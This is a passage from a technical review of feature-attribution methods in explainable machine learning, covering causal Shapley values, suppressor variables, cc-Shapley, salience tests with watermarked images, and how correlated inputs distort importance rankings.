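Effect plots can use a causal graph too. For a causal dependence plot, Loftus and colleagues use each person's data to work out the noise in the causal equations, set one input to a new value, recalculate the inputs it affects, and run the model. If each year of age also adds a year in work, Ana's curve for age rises to $10.70 at 21, which is the wage model's output for age 21 and three years in work. An ordinary ICE curve keeps her at two years in work and rises only to $10.20.

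Loftus and colleagues call this a total dependence plot. If the other inputs stay as they are, the result is a natural direct dependence plot, which they prove is identical to a partial dependence plot. A partial dependence plot is therefore a correct answer to a narrower causal question. In the worked example, the total curve for x₁ has a slope of 0.8 if X₁ causes X₂ and is flat if X₂ causes X₁, while the direct curve is flat in both cases.

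In a simulation of parental income P, school funding and graduate salaries, the total curve of a perfect model follows 2P³ − P², so it dips slightly until P = 1/3 and then climbs to 1 at P = 1. The true direct effect of income is negative, but the direct curve of a random forest trained on the simulated data rose with income. Although the causal graph was correct, the plot showed the forest's behavior rather than the true effect.

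### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley methods become slow with hundreds of inputs. In October 2026, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues published a faster alternative in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Ordinary integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 1 in the worked example. The causal version writes each input as a function c of its causes plus a remainder h, which depends on the position α along the path from the baseline to the case:

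x₂ = c(x₁) + h(α)

The chain rule then splits the credit for the change in x₂:

∫ ∂f/∂x₂ · dx₂/dα dα = ∫ ∂f/∂x₂ · h′(α) dα + ∫ ∂f/∂x₂ · c′(x₁) · dx₁/dα dα

The first term on the right is the direct effect of x₂, and the second is the indirect effect of x₁ through x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), ∂f/∂x₂ is 1, c′ is 0.8, x₁ rises by 1 and h rises by 0.2. The scores are therefore 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. In practice, the analyst fits a model for c that predicts each input from its causes.

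Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the graph, but the points the model receives still lie on the straight line, so the path can still run through impossible cases. The graph only changes how the method divides the credit at each point.

The example now looks like this, with the score of x₁ before that of x₂:

| Method | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
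| Conditional Shapley values | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley flow (sum of outgoing arrows) | 0.8, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Slope of the total dependence plot | 0.8, 1 | 0, 1 |

The four graph-based Shapley and gradient methods agree when the input the model uses is the cause. When that input is the effect, they differ in how much of its credit they give to the upstream cause.

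Michiels and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they trained a lasso on data generated from known causal equations with 100 to 1,000 inputs. They compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true effects on the model's output, which they calculated with the do-operator. Among root inputs, which have no causes in the graph, the new method, causal integrated gradients, matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients took minutes, and the Shapley methods took hours. To keep the run time manageable, the researchers used fewer samples for causal Shapley values on the largest problems, which may have reduced that method's accuracy.

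The focus on root inputs favours the new method, causal integrated gradients. Measured the same way, the true effects in the worked example are 0.8 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₂ should rank first, but the method ranks x₁ first. It still did best in the test when the ranking covered all inputs, though Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that it may give too little credit to inputs in the middle of a causal path.

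The second test used simulated gene activity in 10,000 cells. Transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off, drove the cells' development, and a neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and an ideal one scores 100, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8 at finding the genes for the factors that drove development. This was the highest score of any method tested, but causal and conditional Shapley values were too slow to include.

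The researchers then damaged the part of the graph that contained these genes:

| Share of arrows affected | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Arrows pointing the wrong way did the most harm, while arrows for links that don't exist did little, probably because the fitted model estimates no relationship along them. An analyst who is unsure whether a link exists therefore risks less by including it than by leaving it out, but has to get its direction right.

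The third test used real blood cells, some of which researchers had treated with interferon-beta, a protein that triggers an immune response. A neural network used 6,941 genes to predict which cells had been treated. Nobody knows the true graph, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a database of published gene interactions. They checked the results against regulatory links inferred from the cells' data. Causal integrated gradients ranked the transcription factors that responded to the treatment higher than the other methods did, and its enrichment score was two to three times as large.

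It did worse at finding the genes whose activity had changed. Depending on the cell type, these made up 34% to 52% of its top ten, compared with 94% to 100% for ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Michiels and colleagues attribute this to the fact that regulators rarely change much themselves. But a method that moves credit upstream will tend to favour transcription factors whatever the cells are doing, which would help it on a test that compared the responsive factors with all other genes. The simulated cells provide better evidence that the method uses more than the graph's structure. In that test, it gave high ranks to the particular factors behind each of six stages of development, while ordinary integrated gradients did so for none.

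### Genes and tumour stage

Doctors often judge a genetic test by how much it improves a prediction that already uses clinical information. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) argue that this undervalues genes, because genes may affect the outcome partly by affecting the stage of the disease. They used a random forest to predict how long each of 845 patients with colorectal cancer would live without a relapse.

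Their measure of accuracy was the C-index, roughly the probability that the model correctly predicts which of two patients will relapse first. Guessing gives 0.5. The forest reached 0.754, and a version without the genes reached 0.731, so the genes seemed to add only 0.023. Shapley values divide the whole gain of 0.254 over guessing:

| Input | Ordinary (conditional) | Asymmetric, genes before stage |
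|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Most of the difference between 0.023 and 0.130 comes from sharing credit among correlated inputs, which needs no causal graph. The arrow from genes to stage adds the remaining 0.043, and some of that is unjustified if advanced tumours also alter gene activity. A hospital that already knows a patient's tumour stage and is deciding whether to pay for a gene test still needs the 0.023 figure.

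van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading even the asymmetric values as causal without further assumptions. They did not use causal Shapley values because they would have had to say why the genes correlate with age, gender and tumour site, and clinical researchers often don't know.

### Credit for an input the model ignores

In the worked example, x₁ gets a credit of up to 0.8 even though the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi criticized conditional values for this kind of result, but if X₁ causes X₂, the credit here has a definite meaning, because changing the real x₁ by 1 changes the output by 0.8 on average. The 0.4 that conditional values give x₁ has no such meaning if X₂ causes X₁. Michiels and colleagues call the credit for upstream inputs a deliberate choice and say their method is not meant for debugging a model.

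Whether this is a fault therefore depends on how people use the score. In the census example, the high score for sex does not show that the program reads that entry, since the score could be just as high if the program used only marital status and occupation. Someone who concludes that sex influences the predictions through those inputs is right if the arrows in the causal graph are correct. An analyst who uses a causal graph should report separate direct and indirect scores, because a single score does not distinguish between these two readings. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefit, and they advise checking the relationships with an expert in the subject.

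A causal graph of the inputs does not settle every question about individual decisions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Her credit played no part because the bank never looked at it. If half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are unrelated, ordinary Shapley values still assign −1/8 to both gender and credit. Causal Shapley values give the same result because neither input affects the other. Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer by modelling the credit check as a separate step and holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. This requires a causal model of the decision process as well as of the inputs.

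### The target is not in the graph

All of these methods explain the model's output. Loftus and colleagues say that their causal model covers the predictors and need not include the outcome. The glucose example shows how much this leaves out. Its graph of the inputs has one arrow, from breakfast C to the reading G. Suppose the model returns G − 0.4·C, which properly corrects the reading for breakfast. A patient who ate 160 units of carbohydrate instead of the average 60 gets a marginal score of −40 for breakfast and a causal Shapley value of −20. The asymmetric value is 0, because a larger breakfast raises the reading by as much as the model subtracts.

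The graph has improved the score for breakfast, but the reading still gets credit as if it were a cause. None of the methods can show that the reading is an effect of the disease, because the graph has no arrow from the disease to the reading.

In many diagnostic models, every input is a symptom caused by the disease. If the symptoms do not affect one another, changing one leaves the others as they are, so causal Shapley values are the same as marginal ones.

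## The case for crediting only inputs related to the target

In the glucose example, the breakfast received a causal Shapley value of −20 even with a correct causal graph of the inputs, although one breakfast has nothing to do with whether a patient has diabetes. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Jörg Martin and their colleagues regard such scores as errors. They want an explanation to credit an input only if it is statistically related to the target.

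### Suppressors

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the problem with blood pressure and age. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. To put numbers on this, let the typical reading be 100 plus half the person's age, with the disease adding 20:

| Age | Typical reading without the disease | Typical reading with the disease |
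|---|---|---|
| 30 | 115 | 135 |
| 70 | 135 | 155 |

A blood pressure reading of 135 suggests the disease in a 30-year-old but not in a 70-year-old. A good model therefore subtracts half the patient's age from the reading. This gives age a negative weight, although age alone does not help predict whether someone has the disease. Statisticians call an input a suppressor if it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Blood pressure is a collider here, since both age and the disease affect it. In photographs, the lighting or the weather can be a suppressor.

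The smallest example from Haufe and colleagues has two inputs. The target Y and the input X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. When Y = 1 and X₂ = 1, X₁ is 0 and the output is 1.

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

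Marginal Shapley values give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Conditional Shapley values give each input 1/2, because x₂ is uninformative alone but determines the target once x₁ is known. Causal Shapley values also give each input 1/2. All three methods therefore credit x₂, even though it is independent of the target.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the objection into a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every input it gives a non-zero score, or at least a statistically significant one, is associated with the target.

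Proponents argue that the usual applications of XAI assume that only inputs related to the target receive credit. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis depends heavily on age, and who knows that age has no bearing on the disease, may reject a model that is correctly adjusting for age. If an aptitude test gives men 5 points more than equally able women, a hiring model that subtracts those points will give sex an importance score, which an auditor could mistake for evidence of discrimination. A biologist who uses importance scores to choose genes for an experiment could waste the experiment on a gene that only corrects another measurement. Someone who changes a suppressor to improve the target will not affect the target.

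Studying the model more closely would not prevent these mistakes. Suppose X₁ and X₂ were independent standard normal variables and Y were their sum. The best model would again be f = x₁ + x₂, and the marginal scores for the case (0, 1) would again be 0 and 1. But X₂ would now account for half the variation in the target, whereas in the suppressor example it accounts for none. Because the two models are identical, an analyst would need to know something about the data to tell the situations apart.

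Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for these uses. The number of storks, for example, would have the property because it is associated with the number of births.

### From weights to patterns

For linear models, Haufe proposed a correction in 2014, in work on brain imaging. It multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. In the example, X₁ has a variance of 2, X₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1. With w = (1, 1), this gives

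Σw = (2 − 1, −1 + 1) = (1, 0)

The suppressor, X₂, now scores zero. Each entry of the result, which Haufe called an activation pattern, is the covariance between one input and the model's output, and the best model's output equals Y, which is unrelated to X₂.

This holds only if the model has removed the noise completely. If training had stopped at f = x₁ + 0.5·x₂, the pattern would be (1.5, −0.5), and the suppressor would again have a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues cite two extensions to non-linear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, and say that both have the association property under well-defined conditions.

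### Which methods spare the suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out the scores of common methods for a slightly more general case. The target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₁ is the target plus noise, X₂ is pure noise, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear classifier gives X₂ a weight −c·s₁/s₂ times that of X₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noises, so the weight of X₂ is zero only if c is zero. With c = −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor X₂ has more than twice the weight of the informative input X₁, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs would not solve the problem.

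| Methods that credit the suppressor | Methods that give it zero |
|---|---|
| Model weights and gradients | Haufe's pattern |
| LIME | Plot of the average output among cases with the same value of the input |
| Integrated gradients | FIRM, which measures how much that average varies |
| Permutation importance | Shapley values of R², with one model for all subsets |
| Partial dependence plots | |
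| Nearest counterfactuals | |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | |
| Shapley values of R², with a new model for each subset | |

The two entries for R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for, explain why researchers describe Shapley values differently. Haufe and colleagues write that the result may depend on the value function, while Martin and Haufe say the favourable result holds only for that example and for a particular approximation.

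The two-input example supports the more cautious reading. If the analyst trains a new model for each subset, R² is 1/2 with X₁ alone, 0 with X₂ alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values then give 3/4 of the credit to X₁ and 1/4 to X₂, the suppressor. The approximation keeps the full model's weights and multiplies each by the input's correlation with the target. X₂ has no such correlation, so it would score zero whatever its weight.

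Asymmetric Shapley values can also give the suppressor no credit. If the analyst puts X₂ before X₁, X₂ adds nothing and scores 0, while X₁ scores 1. But this order requires a causal arrow from the suppressor to the input it corrects. If a hidden source of noise affects both inputs, neither has to come first, and the asymmetric scores equal the conditional ones.

A common type of test for explanations, called a faithfulness metric, removes the inputs with the highest scores and checks whether the model gets worse. Such tests also favour methods that credit suppressors. In the example, replacing x₂ with zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a method that gave x₂ a high score would pass. Wilming and colleagues conclude that faithfulness metrics have the same fault as the methods they evaluate.

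### Intervening on the context

Haufe's pattern considers each input separately. Martin and Haufe wanted a score that takes account of combinations but still gives suppressors zero. Their method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), keeps the Shapley weights and changes what they average. The contribution of input Xⱼ in the context of a set S of other inputs becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ = xⱼ, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

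The analyst observes the input under study but sets the context from outside. Setting a collider, unlike observing it, creates no association between its causes.

One patient in the glucose example ate 110 units of carbohydrate and has a reading of 129. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 0.15. The reading alone doesn't change this probability, because 129 is halfway between the typical values with and without the disease. The breakfast alone doesn't change it either. Together they lower it to almost 0, because such a large breakfast fully accounts for the reading. The conventional calculation credits each input with half of the drop.

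Under cc-Shapley, the breakfast scores zero because knowing the breakfast adds no information about diabetes after someone has set the reading to 129. When the analyst scores the reading, the breakfast is the context. Nothing in the model causes the breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and the reading keeps its contribution.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
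| Conventional Shapley values of Y | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The cc-Shapley scores add up to only half of the change in the probability. In the example with X₁ = Y − X₂, they are 1/2 and 0, although the prediction is 1. The scores therefore can't be read as shares of a prediction. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the scores generally do not add up, and they consider it essential to treat the input being scored differently from its context. Intervening on every input at once would remove this difference, but no reading would then get any credit, because glucose does not cause diabetes.

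The method can also correct the sign of the value assigned to a real risk factor. In another simulation, the inputs were body mass index, fasting glucose and average blood sugar. A high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but it also raised both blood values directly. Conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, because it could explain high blood readings without diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the expected sign.

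For a test on real data, Martin and Haufe used a published causal graph and measurements of eight proteins in cells, each sorted into three levels. The target was the level of the protein PKA. Taken alone, high levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly higher levels of PKA. The conventional scores for PKC were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values showed the slight positive relation. Some conventional scores for high levels of a third protein, P38, were also negative, which did not match its association with PKA.

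This is modest evidence. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so Martin and Haufe compared the results with the associations of single inputs, which their method favours by design. The method also needs a causal graph that includes the target and two fitted models for every input and every context.

### Tetrominoes and watermarks

Researchers can test explanations more directly by building images in which they know where the information is. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks (tetrominoes) on noisy backgrounds and trained classifiers to tell the images apart. In some datasets, neighbouring background pixels were correlated. A pixel beside a shape could then help a model subtract the noise from a pixel inside the shape, which made the outside pixel a suppressor. The team compared 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model. Popular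 methods often did no better than random scores or edge-detection filters that don't use the model.

The result for the filters suggested that something other than suppression might be at work. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, therefore tested whether image explanations respond to what a model has learned or simply to what stands out in the picture. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained networks on three versions of the data:

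- **Confounded:** a translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures.
- **Balanced:** the watermark is on half of the pictures of each animal, so it carries no information about the class.
- **No watermark:** the pictures are unaltered.

The networks learned to use the watermark when it was informative. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, networks trained in the confounded setting scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 on the balanced ones. The researchers then gave every network each test picture with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture.

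In all three settings, this ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%. When all three settings were pooled, training explained 8% to 31%, mainly because the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

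The team also reversed the brightness scale so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures showed the same thing and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. A third did so in two of the three settings. One likely reason is that methods such as integrated gradients multiply a pixel's gradient by the difference between its value and a baseline. If the baseline is zero, pixels with high values tend to get high scores whatever they show.

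Clark and colleagues conclude that these explanations depend more on salience than on information about the target. The finding is also a problem for people who only want explanations to be true to the model, because the maps for networks that relied on the watermark looked almost the same as the maps for networks that had no reason to. A bright watermark in such a map therefore could not show that the network had taken a shortcut.

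The experiment has limits. The researchers discarded the signs of the scores, which could have shown whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog". They tested only one standard type of network and used each method's default settings. A watermark may also affect the output of a network trained without watermarks, in which case a high score would be correct. The results come from images and may not apply to tables, whose columns have no edges or brightness to stand out.

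### The model does use the suppressor

Defenders of marginal scores can answer that a suppressor deserves credit because the model uses it. In the example f = x₁ + x₂, changing x₂ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. If a hospital deleted the age field because age scored zero, its diagnoses would get worse. Even with a new model trained on X₁ alone, the mean squared error in the example would rise from 0 to 1/2.

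Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model uses, which is what a developer needs to know to remove unused ones. But they question what "using" an input means when the output is statistically independent of it. Changing the value typed in for X₂ changes the output, but when the real X₂ rises by 1, X₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same.

Both descriptions are accurate, so an explanation that gives only one is incomplete. Readers who see a zero for the suppressor won't learn that the model depends on it, which matters when its values are wrong or missing, and a non-zero score doesn't show that the suppressor has no link with the target. cc-Shapley goes furthest toward describing the target instead of the model. It scores inputs for the target Y without referring to any trained model, so an auditor cannot use it to learn what a given program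 does.

An analyst could report, for each input, whether the model's output depends on it and whether it is associated with the target when taken alone. In the blood-pressure model, age would then appear as "used, not associated", which is what a suspicious doctor needs to know. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work that sorts inputs similarly, by combining a model of all the inputs with separate tests of each.

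### Light switches and ciphers

One-at-a-time tests fail when inputs matter only in combination. For example, a hallway lamp with two switches may be on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the position of one switch carries no information about the lamp, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. *Null importance* uses this relation, known as exclusive-or, to show that an input can be unrelated to the target on its own but informative once another input is known.

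The statistical association property, read literally, requires a score of zero for both switches, although only they control the lamp. Martin and Haufe agree that scores for single inputs are not enough. The tetromino benchmark has the same difficulty. In its exclusive-or version, both shapes appear in every picture, and the class depends on whether both are bright, both are dark, or one is bright and the other dark. Each pixel alone is independent of the class, but the benchmark still counts the pixels of both shapes as important.

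If the rule also credited inputs that are informative in combination with others, it would no longer exclude suppressors such as age, which becomes informative once the doctor knows the blood pressure.

No statistical rule can separate the two cases in general. Suppose Y is a secret bit, X₂ is a random key, and X₁ is the encrypted bit, which equals 1 when exactly one of the other two is 1. Anyone who has the encrypted bit and the key can recover the secret, but the key is unrelated to the secret, so it is a suppressor. In both this example and the lamp example, the same four combinations of X₁, X₂ and Y each occur a quarter of the time, and only the direction of the causal arrows differs.

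cc-Shapley does distinguish them, because it uses the arrows. When Y = 1, each switch scores 1/4, while in the cipher the encrypted bit scores 1/4 and the key scores 0. Martin and Haufe's proof accordingly gives a zero to inputs that have no open path to the target in the graph. For the switches, this departs from the literal association property, and it gives the more sensible answer. The price is that someone has to know the graph.

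### What a zero score establishes

The association property defines what a non-zero score should mean, but people also act on scores of zero, such as when they remove an input or declare a model free of bias. *Null importance* distinguishes several claims that a zero might support. The table applies these claims to a suppressor, one of the light switches, and an unused copy of an input that causes the target.

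| Claim | Suppressor | Light switch | Unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's formula ignores the input | False | False | True |
| The input alone carries no information about the target | True | True | False |
| The input adds no information once the others are known | False | False | True |
| A model without the input could predict equally well | False | False | True |
| Setting the input leaves the target's distribution unchanged | True | True | True |

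The last row is correct for the switch, even though flipping it always changes the lamp. If someone fixes one switch in the "up" position and the other remains random, the lamp is still on half the time, because the first switch's effect when the other is up cancels its effect when the other is down.

Because of cancellation, a zero from many methods also doesn't prove that the model ignores an input. Integrated gradients always gives zero to an ignored input, but it can also give zero to an input whose positive and negative slopes balance along the path. Similarly, a partial dependence plot can be flat for an input that the model uses. For f = x₁·x₂ with independent inputs, the plot for x₁ is flat if x₂ averages zero, although the output depends on x₁ whenever x₂ is nonzero.

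An input's causal Shapley value is certain to be zero if setting the input never changes the expected output, whichever other inputs are already set. An input that has no effect when set alone can still get a nonzero score. In the example with X₁ = Y − X₂, setting only the real X₂ leaves the average output at 0, but X₂ still scores 1/2 because setting it changes the output once X₁ is fixed.

Some measures do show whether the claim they are meant to test is true. Leave-one-covariate-out importance compares the lowest error that a type of model can reach with and without an input, and it is zero exactly when models of that type can predict equally well without the input. The result can depend on the type of model. If Y = X₁² and X₂ = X₁², a linear model needs X₂, but a flexible model can predict Y from X₁ alone.

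In simulations by the same researchers, this measure gave little importance to the inputs that determined the target when those inputs came in nearly identical pairs, because either member of a pair could replace the other. MinShap, which uses an input's smallest contribution instead of its average, gave every input zero importance when the target depended only on interactions between inputs.

A method that gave every input a score of zero would satisfy the statistical association property. The property only prevents a method from crediting inputs unrelated to the target, so a related input can still score zero, and a zero score is no reason to delete an input. To decide whether to drop the age field from the blood-pressure model, the hospital would have to train a model without age and compare the two models' errors.

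## How much correlated inputs distort explanations

Ignoring correlations between inputs matters in practice only if it changes an explanation's scores enough to mislead someone. To measure the change, researchers generate data from an equation they choose, train a model on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks the inputs by their importance in the equation.

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members writing in their own names, published a large test of this kind in the paper *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They consider this pattern of correlations typical of credit-risk and economic data, where most relationships are weak and a few are stronger. The target was always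 a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a gradient-boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They then ranked the inputs using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, compared the rankings with the true coefficients, and repeated everything 500 times.

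Rank agreement was close to 1 when inputs were independent. When they were correlated, the median agreement for the top ten inputs typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. A method that put the most important of ten inputs last and kept the other nine in order would score 0.45. In many runs, some of the three inputs with the largest true effects fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no effect rose into the top ten.

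Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under realistic conditions. Their results are good evidence that something goes wrong between the data and the ranking, but they don't show where. The fitted model may differ from the true equation, the explanation method may misdescribe the model, or the true coefficients may be the wrong standard for judging the scores. Better explanation software would help only if the method misdescribes the model.

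### Two models that predict almost equally well

Suppose that Y = X₁, and that X₁ and X₂ are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.99. The model f = x₁ is exactly right. The model f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 has a mean squared error of

E[(X₁ − X₂)²] / 4 = (1 + 1 − 2·0.99) / 4 = 0.005

which is half a percent of the target's variance. For the case (1, 1), the scores of x₁ and x₂ are as follows.

| Method | f = x₁ | f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
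|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Even an unlimited sample of background rows would not bring the two models' marginal scores closer together. In any linear model, each marginal score is the input's coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean, so the scores of 0.5 describe the second model correctly. If those scores mislead someone about Y, the error arose when the model was trained.

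Training can easily produce a model like the second one. If the target also contained noise with a standard deviation of 1, a linear regression on 200 cases would estimate the coefficient of X₂ with a standard error of 0.5, so an estimate of 0.5 instead of 0 would not be unusual. With 50,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.03. But more data cannot help if the training procedure itself spreads the weight across both inputs. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. With a penalty factor of 0.1, it gives coefficients of 0.52 and 0.43 in this example, even with unlimited data.

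The conditional scores hardly differ between the models, but x₂ gets 0.495 even when the model is exact. Janzing and colleagues would call that score an error, but Frye and colleagues would not. Since the model and the calculation are both perfect, they disagree only about what counts as a correct score.

### Accurate models with different rankings

Models with similar accuracy often rank correlated inputs differently. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, used nine measurements, most of them strongly correlated, from heart scans of 2,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Five types of classifier predicted a person's sex from these measurements with an accuracy of about 0.84, but SHAP ranked the measurements in a different order for each classifier. The mass of the left ventricle always came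 first, but its volume at its fullest came third for one classifier and last for another.

Salih and colleagues then replaced the nine measurements with four uncorrelated combinations of them. SHAP gave the same order for four of the classifiers, and the fifth differed only in the last two places. This suggests that correlation had allowed the classifiers to reach similar accuracy in different ways. However, four inputs have only 24 possible orders, while nine have 362,880, so we would expect some extra agreement. The combinations also mix the measurements, so a doctor cannot tell from their ranking which measurement matters.

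Caraker and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to relying on one trained model, and write that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. They prove that when two correlated inputs have the same role, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance up to half the time. For boosted trees, under simplified assumptions about how the trees choose their splits, the input that happens to come first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much.

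Their remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and reports inputs with the same role as tied. Averaging removes random differences between training runs but not the systematic tendencies of the training method. Ridge regression, for instance, would split the weight in the example above every time. The average also describes a collection of models, but a bank usually uses a single model to decide about a customer.

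### When shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Explanation methods can also mislead when the model predicts real cases well, because they use its outputs for artificial cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argued that this extrapolation explains why permutation importance often overstates correlated inputs. Zhou joined them for the final version, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (2021). In their simulation, the target was

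Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0·X₆ + 0.5·X₇ + 0.8·X₈ + 1.2·X₉ + 1.5·X₁₀ + noise

All inputs were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only X₁ and X₂ were ever correlated. The researchers ran 50 simulations with 2,000 cases each. Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly for linear regressions, random forests and neural networks. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₃, X₄ and X₅ for the forests and neural networks, although all five have the same coefficient. It often ranked them above X₉ too. For linear regression, the order remained correct, as expected, because the importance of an input in a linear model is on average twice its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of correlation.

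In a smaller test of a forest, the target was X₁ plus a little noise, X₂ had no effect, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Where there were data, the forest's output depended almost only on X₁. No cases had a high X₁ and a low X₂, so for that combination each tree returned the average of cases from one end of the data or the other. Some trees in effect followed X₁ and others followed X₂. Shuffling X₂ created such combinations, which changed the forest's output and made X₂ appear important. By contrast, the outputs of neural networks outside the data varied widely from one trained network to the next.

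Sample size also matters. In a variant of the simulation with up to 5,000 cases, the inflation disappeared at weak correlations as the sample grew, but at strong correlations it only shrank. The Bank of England test had mostly weak correlations and 50,000 rows, so such extrapolation may not explain its whole decline. However, 50 inputs allow more unusual combinations than ten.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with neural networks that predicted almost perfectly. This time, shuffling gave X₁ and X₂ about the same importance in the networks as when the inputs were uncorrelated. It still overstated their importance in the random forests, which were less accurate. The harm from extrapolation therefore depends on what the particular model has learned.

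Their most striking result comes from 506 records of Boston house prices. The model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. For a home worth $8,800, with a predicted price of $6,000, SHAP gave the property-tax rate a score of +$448,000. One of the artificial cases in the calculation had a predicted price of about minus $1 million. Shuffling gave ZN, an input describing land zoning, an importance of about 220. When the researchers restricted the shuffled values to realistic ones, this importance fell to 0.72 with one technique and 54 with another, so the corrected value is uncertain.

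A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A tree can only return averages of values from its training data, while products of inputs can grow without limit. But forests did worst in the simulation, so choosing a particular type of model doesn't reliably prevent distortion. When an explanation method relies on off-distribution inputs, a biased model can also look fair to an auditor.

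Researchers have a similar worry about overwriting part of a neural network's internal activity, which they often do to find out what that part does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common techniques for doing this create states outside the network's natural range. Some are harmless, but others activate pathways that normal inputs never use, so the expected answer can come from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. On one of their two tasks, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unnatural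 activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes did so in one test, which searched for an effect after excluding the directions most likely to carry it.

### Different yardsticks for importance

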